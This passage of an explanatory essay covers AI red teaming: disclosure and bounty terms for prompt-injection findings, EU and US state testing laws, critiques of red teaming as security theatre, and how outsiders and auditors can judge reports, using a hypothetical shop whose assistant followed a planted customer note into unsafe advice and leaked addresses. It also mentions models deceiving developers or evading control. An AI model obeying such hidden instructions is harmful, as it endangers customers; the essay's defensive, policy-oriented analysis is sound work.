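The shop should wait until the people affected have a working protection, such as the restricted order lookup, but not until the model ignores every hidden instruction, since that may never happen. The supplier can retrain its model afterwards, and the shop's testers can check the result with wordings the supplier has not seen.

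If strangers are already using the attack, the shop should publish the protective measures at once, even if some recipients haven't finished, because waiting mainly keeps the victims uninformed. Recipients also need to know whether the finder has told anyone else, because they have to deal with a flaw sooner if it is about to become public. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only Google's programme for security flaws and the form of CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, include this question. A finder who uses any other form should put the planned publication date in the first line of the description.

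### Bounties and the price of silence

A bounty can undermine coordinated disclosure if the company pays only finders who keep quiet. A short period of silence protects customers while engineers fix the flaw, but if the silence has no end date, the company can leave the flaw in place. If the terms also forbid the finder to warn other developers, their users stay exposed to a known flaw.

Longpre and colleagues record some route to public disclosure in the large security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content, they record neither a route to public disclosure nor any sharing with other organisations. A finder's freedom to publish may therefore depend on whether the company classes the finding as a security flaw or as harmful content, which is often debatable for a jailbreak. Finders may want to ask about the classification before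 sending the full details.

If the shop ever pays for reports about its assistant, it could put these terms on its website:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Length of the silence | Until the repair, or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first |
| Other affected companies | The finder may tell them in confidence from the first day |
| What the finder may publish afterwards | The kind of attack, the technique and the mitigation |
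| What stays confidential | Customers' data, and payloads that still work on any known system |
| Payment | Depends on the quality of the report, and does not fall if the finder publishes on time |
| No answer from the shop | The 90 days run anyway |

The fourth term could stop the finder from ever disclosing the payload if the supplier never improves its model. The shop should therefore let the finder show the payload in confidence to a university or government institute that wants to check the claim. The deadline runs even when nobody replies, so the shop can't keep the finder quiet for longer by ignoring messages.

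## What the law asks for and how outsiders can judge a red-team report

Few people outside a company see its payloads, test logs or list of untested cells, so most outsiders have to judge its red teaming from what it publishes. The European Union and three US states now have some rules on what the largest AI developers must test, disclose or open to inspection. The shop trains no model of its own, so none of the duties below apply to it, but its supplier may have to meet all of them.

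### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct requirement. Certain developers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must test for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

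According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission is reviewing this threshold. A model that generates language counts as general-purpose from 10²³ operations. A developer whose model took 10²⁴ operations to train therefore has other duties under the Act but would not normally have to do adversarial testing.

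Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, whose Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Once a harmonised European standard exists, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply with their duties to the extent that the standard covers them. A developer that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

Article 55 requires developers to document their tests but not to publish them, and the authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. The article also doesn't specify who should do the testing, so a developer could comply with it by using only its own staff and telling the public nothing about the results.

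### New York and Illinois

The American state laws rely more on disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's earlier law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

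The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. With each new model, they must also summarise the assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, can serve as this summary.

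New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a promise to red-team becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, which also gives developers a reason to promise little.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies independent audits as the main addition to what California and New York already required. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, but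 doesn't have to attack the model. The Act's provisions on frameworks, audits and incident reports do not mention red teaming.

| Law | What the developer must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Carry out and document adversarial testing for systemic risks | The Commission enforces the duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments | No audit; the developer reports how far outsiders took part |
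| Illinois's Act | Much the same as in New York | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

Both state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. Dangerous heater advice would fall outside the definition even if it injured hundreds of customers in separate incidents. If the shop's supplier passes its Illinois audit, the shop still won't know how the model answers heater questions.

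The law makes testing easier in two ways. Giving outsiders a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so they can start before the developer has published its report. Developers must also report when a model deceives them in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Without that exception, they might have to report a successful red-team exercise on deception to the state within 72 hours.

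### What the texts leave open

None of these provisions specifies a number of attempts or names a catalogue. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without identifying any, and it requires technical expertise of auditors but not of the people who test the models.

It is sensible for the law to be somewhat vague about testing methods. ATLAS changes every month, so a law that named one version would soon be out of date, and a developer could meet a minimum of 10,000 attempts with 10,000 versions of one message. But vague requirements also let two developers report the same kind of assessment after very different amounts of work. Lawmakers could let developers choose their methods but require them to state which catalogue and version they used, how many attempts they made and how much they left untested.

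The problem is older than these laws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined President Biden's 2023 executive order, which mentioned red teaming eight times. The order defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, and told federal agencies to develop guidelines. The definition did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they needed or what should happen to the findings. When NIST asked for public comments, even companies with red-teaming experience wanted a clearer definition and concrete guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

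### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. In their 2024 paper, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues think red teaming is useful and that companies may do it well in private. They object to presenting it as the answer to every risk, which they say "verges on security theater".

Part of their evidence comes from six exercises, all from 2023 or earlier, that tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Only three of the six led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its costs. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stay with risks where they succeeded easily, so harder risks may not have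 been tested at all.

All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The sample may have missed such decisions, because the researchers found their cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and a model that its developer abandoned after testing would probably not have produced either. Repairing a fault may also be better than cancelling a product. The lack of detail about repairs is a more serious problem, because outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a fault or only reported it.

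The other part is a survey of 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks. People did the testing by hand in 20 of them and with help from AI in 42. Another 14 used a search procedure that kept changing a prompt until something failed, and 28 attacked a particular component, such as the training data or the model's handling of rare languages. The researchers conclude that the term "red teaming" has no agreed meaning.

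Feffer and colleagues also divided the harms into those with disputed definitions, such as hate speech, and those that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaks of private data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with agreed ones. They consider this a misuse of effort, since some of the "harmful" answers would be acceptable in the right context. The counts depend on how harms are classified, though, and they class questions about building a bomb as disputed. The distinction is still useful to readers because a success rate for hate speech can't be interpreted without the graders' definition, whereas a report on leaked addresses needs little explanation.

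Developers' public responses to this research were mostly muted. In one exception, OpenAI responded to researchers who had got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The researchers published their paper 90 days after first telling the company, which made the attack harder only after publication.

### What practitioners reply

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red teaming works, and respond by drawing on their experience testing more than 100 products. Their cases, such as the repaired flaw in the video-processing application, address some of this skepticism. But the testers selected these cases themselves, and they don't report how many faults they found in total or what share Microsoft repaired.

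Their cases therefore show that red teaming can find serious faults, a point its critics had already accepted. The critics themselves report that each of the six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Majumdar and colleagues side partly with the critics. They call red teaming "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They don't expect an organisation to remove every risk, because knowing about one before launch is already valuable. This position is reasonable if a named person has to accept each remaining risk, as the shop's managing director does.

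Staff at AI laboratories support outside testing too. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The result shows only that the idea is popular in the industry.

Practitioners mostly describe what they find, while critics ask what an outsider can conclude from a public claim. A company can answer the criticism by publishing enough for a reader to follow a fault from its discovery to the retest.

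### A reader's checklist

Feffer and colleagues want every report to give at least the resources used, the results measured against goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. They also offer a longer list of questions, such as whether the testers' resources matched those of a real attacker, what blind spots the team might have, and who must make each repair.

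The checklist below builds on these ideas. Its last column shows what the shop might publish about its own exercise, with invented details.

| Item | What a reader should look for | What the shop might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system and version, the harms, and the limit of acceptable risk set in advance | An isolated copy of the assistant; six of 13 combinations of entry point and harm; no launch while a severe fault is open |
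| Instructions | The testers' goal, time, examples and definition of success | The sheet for each cell, and the day on which testers first saw an example |
| Access and independence | What the testers knew, who chose them and who paid them | One outsider, who began without inside knowledge, and the assistant's developer; the shop paid both |
| Attempts | Numbers for each harm, how many were variants of one message, and the cost | 800 attempts in 18 days, separately for each cell, and two days of unguided search |
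| Grader | Who or what judged success, and how often it was wrong | Software and a model sorted replies; a person confirmed every success and read a sample of the rest |
| Untested cells | How much the testers left out, and why | Seven combinations ranked too low for the time available |
| Fixes | What changed, and who accepted the remaining risks | The shop repaired the address leak; the assistant now sends the manufacturer's manual instead of giving heater advice |
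| Retests | Who repeated the attack, how often, and whether ordinary use still works | A tester who had not written the repair made 20 attempts, then tried ordinary requests |
| Withheld material | What is missing, the reason, and who can see it | The exact messages, because some may work on other systems; an auditor can read them |

Suppose the shop's marketing department writes instead, "Experts attacked our assistant 800 times, and 96% of the attacks failed." This would be true, but it fills only part of one row. It leaves out that a false customer note led to unsafe advice in a quarter of the attempts, and that seven combinations had no tests.

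The row for untested cells is a compromise. Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify significant risks that testers knowingly left out, so that users can see whether the exercise covered their situation. The shop keeps its list of untested cells internal, but it can publish the number and the reason, and show the list to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential.

The instructions given to testers deserve more attention than most readers would give them. Feffer and colleagues point out in their later work that two tests of the same system for the same harm may use instructions that have almost nothing in common. Organisers of a live event may also have explained the task aloud, which a written report won't show. If the shop's team leader gives a tester a hint in casual conversation, it should go into the record.

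Readers shouldn't judge a report simply by counting the rows it covers. A report without retests can still be a useful account of faults, but a success rate can't be interpreted unless the report states how many attempts there were and who judged them.

### Two early exercises

Of the six exercises in the 2024 paper, the crowd exercise that Ganguli and colleagues ran for Anthropic was very open, while OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before its release in 2023 was probably more thorough.

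| Item | Anthropic's crowd exercise | OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Crowdworkers | Hand-picked specialists |
| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | Six to seven months before release |
| Attacks published | All 38,961 | Some examples |
| Cost | Hourly pay, but no full total | Not disclosed |

Outsiders can check much more of the crowd exercise than of the specialists' exercise at OpenAI, because they can regrade the conversations, count the topics and find gaps. OpenAI's specialists had more time and knowledge, and the company used early results to decide what to examine next. The specialists probably explored severe risks in more depth, but readers can't confirm this from the published examples.

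Judging these exercises by openness alone would therefore favour the one that was probably shallower. The problem is worse when the findings are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, did not publish the harmful behaviour its experts found when they tested Claude 2 for national security risks. In such cases the public needs somebody else to look at the evidence.

### What an auditor can check

The Illinois General Assembly's Act gives auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish. To protect secrets, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises, and may forbid copying or restrict their notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

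The Act doesn't explain how to examine a red-team exercise, but the shop's case illustrates one way to do it. Suppose a consumer organisation doubts the shop's published figures, and the shop lets an independent auditor read its restricted files for two days.

She starts by comparing the public report with the full version and checking that the shop left nothing out merely to avoid embarrassment.

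Next she draws a random sample of 60 from the 768 attempts the shop recorded as failures, and grades them without seeing the original grades. If 5% of the 768, or 38, were really successes, the true success rate would be almost 9% instead of 4%. Her sample would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 38, so if she finds none, errors on that scale are unlikely. This calculation doesn't hold if the shop picks the 60 attempts for her.

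She then traces the most serious findings in the first report to their repairs, and watches a tester run the original procedure against the current version. She also reads the list of untested cells and checks that the shop's reasons for skipping them still hold. She compares the log with the bill from the model's supplier. If the bill shows far more requests than the logged attempts can explain, the shop may have left a test that went badly out of the log.

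A ban on copying makes it hard to prove later which file the auditor saw. The shop could publish a cryptographic hash of the log on the last day of testing. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor recalculates the hash from the file she is shown and compares it with the published one. The hash gives attackers nothing they could use, but it can't show that the log was complete when it was hashed.

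Illinois law requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. The report must cover any material departures from the law, the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Even the copy that state officials can request may contain redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. Readers should therefore check the methods first, because an auditor who read only policies and summaries can't vouch for the logs behind them.

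Even if the auditor saw the logs, a clean audit establishes only that the developer substantially complied with the law. A developer with an unambitious framework could comply after very little testing. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the audit's result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year.

An audit might also make testers more cautious about what they write down. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one. Illinois slightly reduces this risk by exempting any auditors' notes that reach the state from public records requests. The shop could ask its auditor to judge how it handled its findings rather than how many it had, so that its testers have no reason to leave any out.
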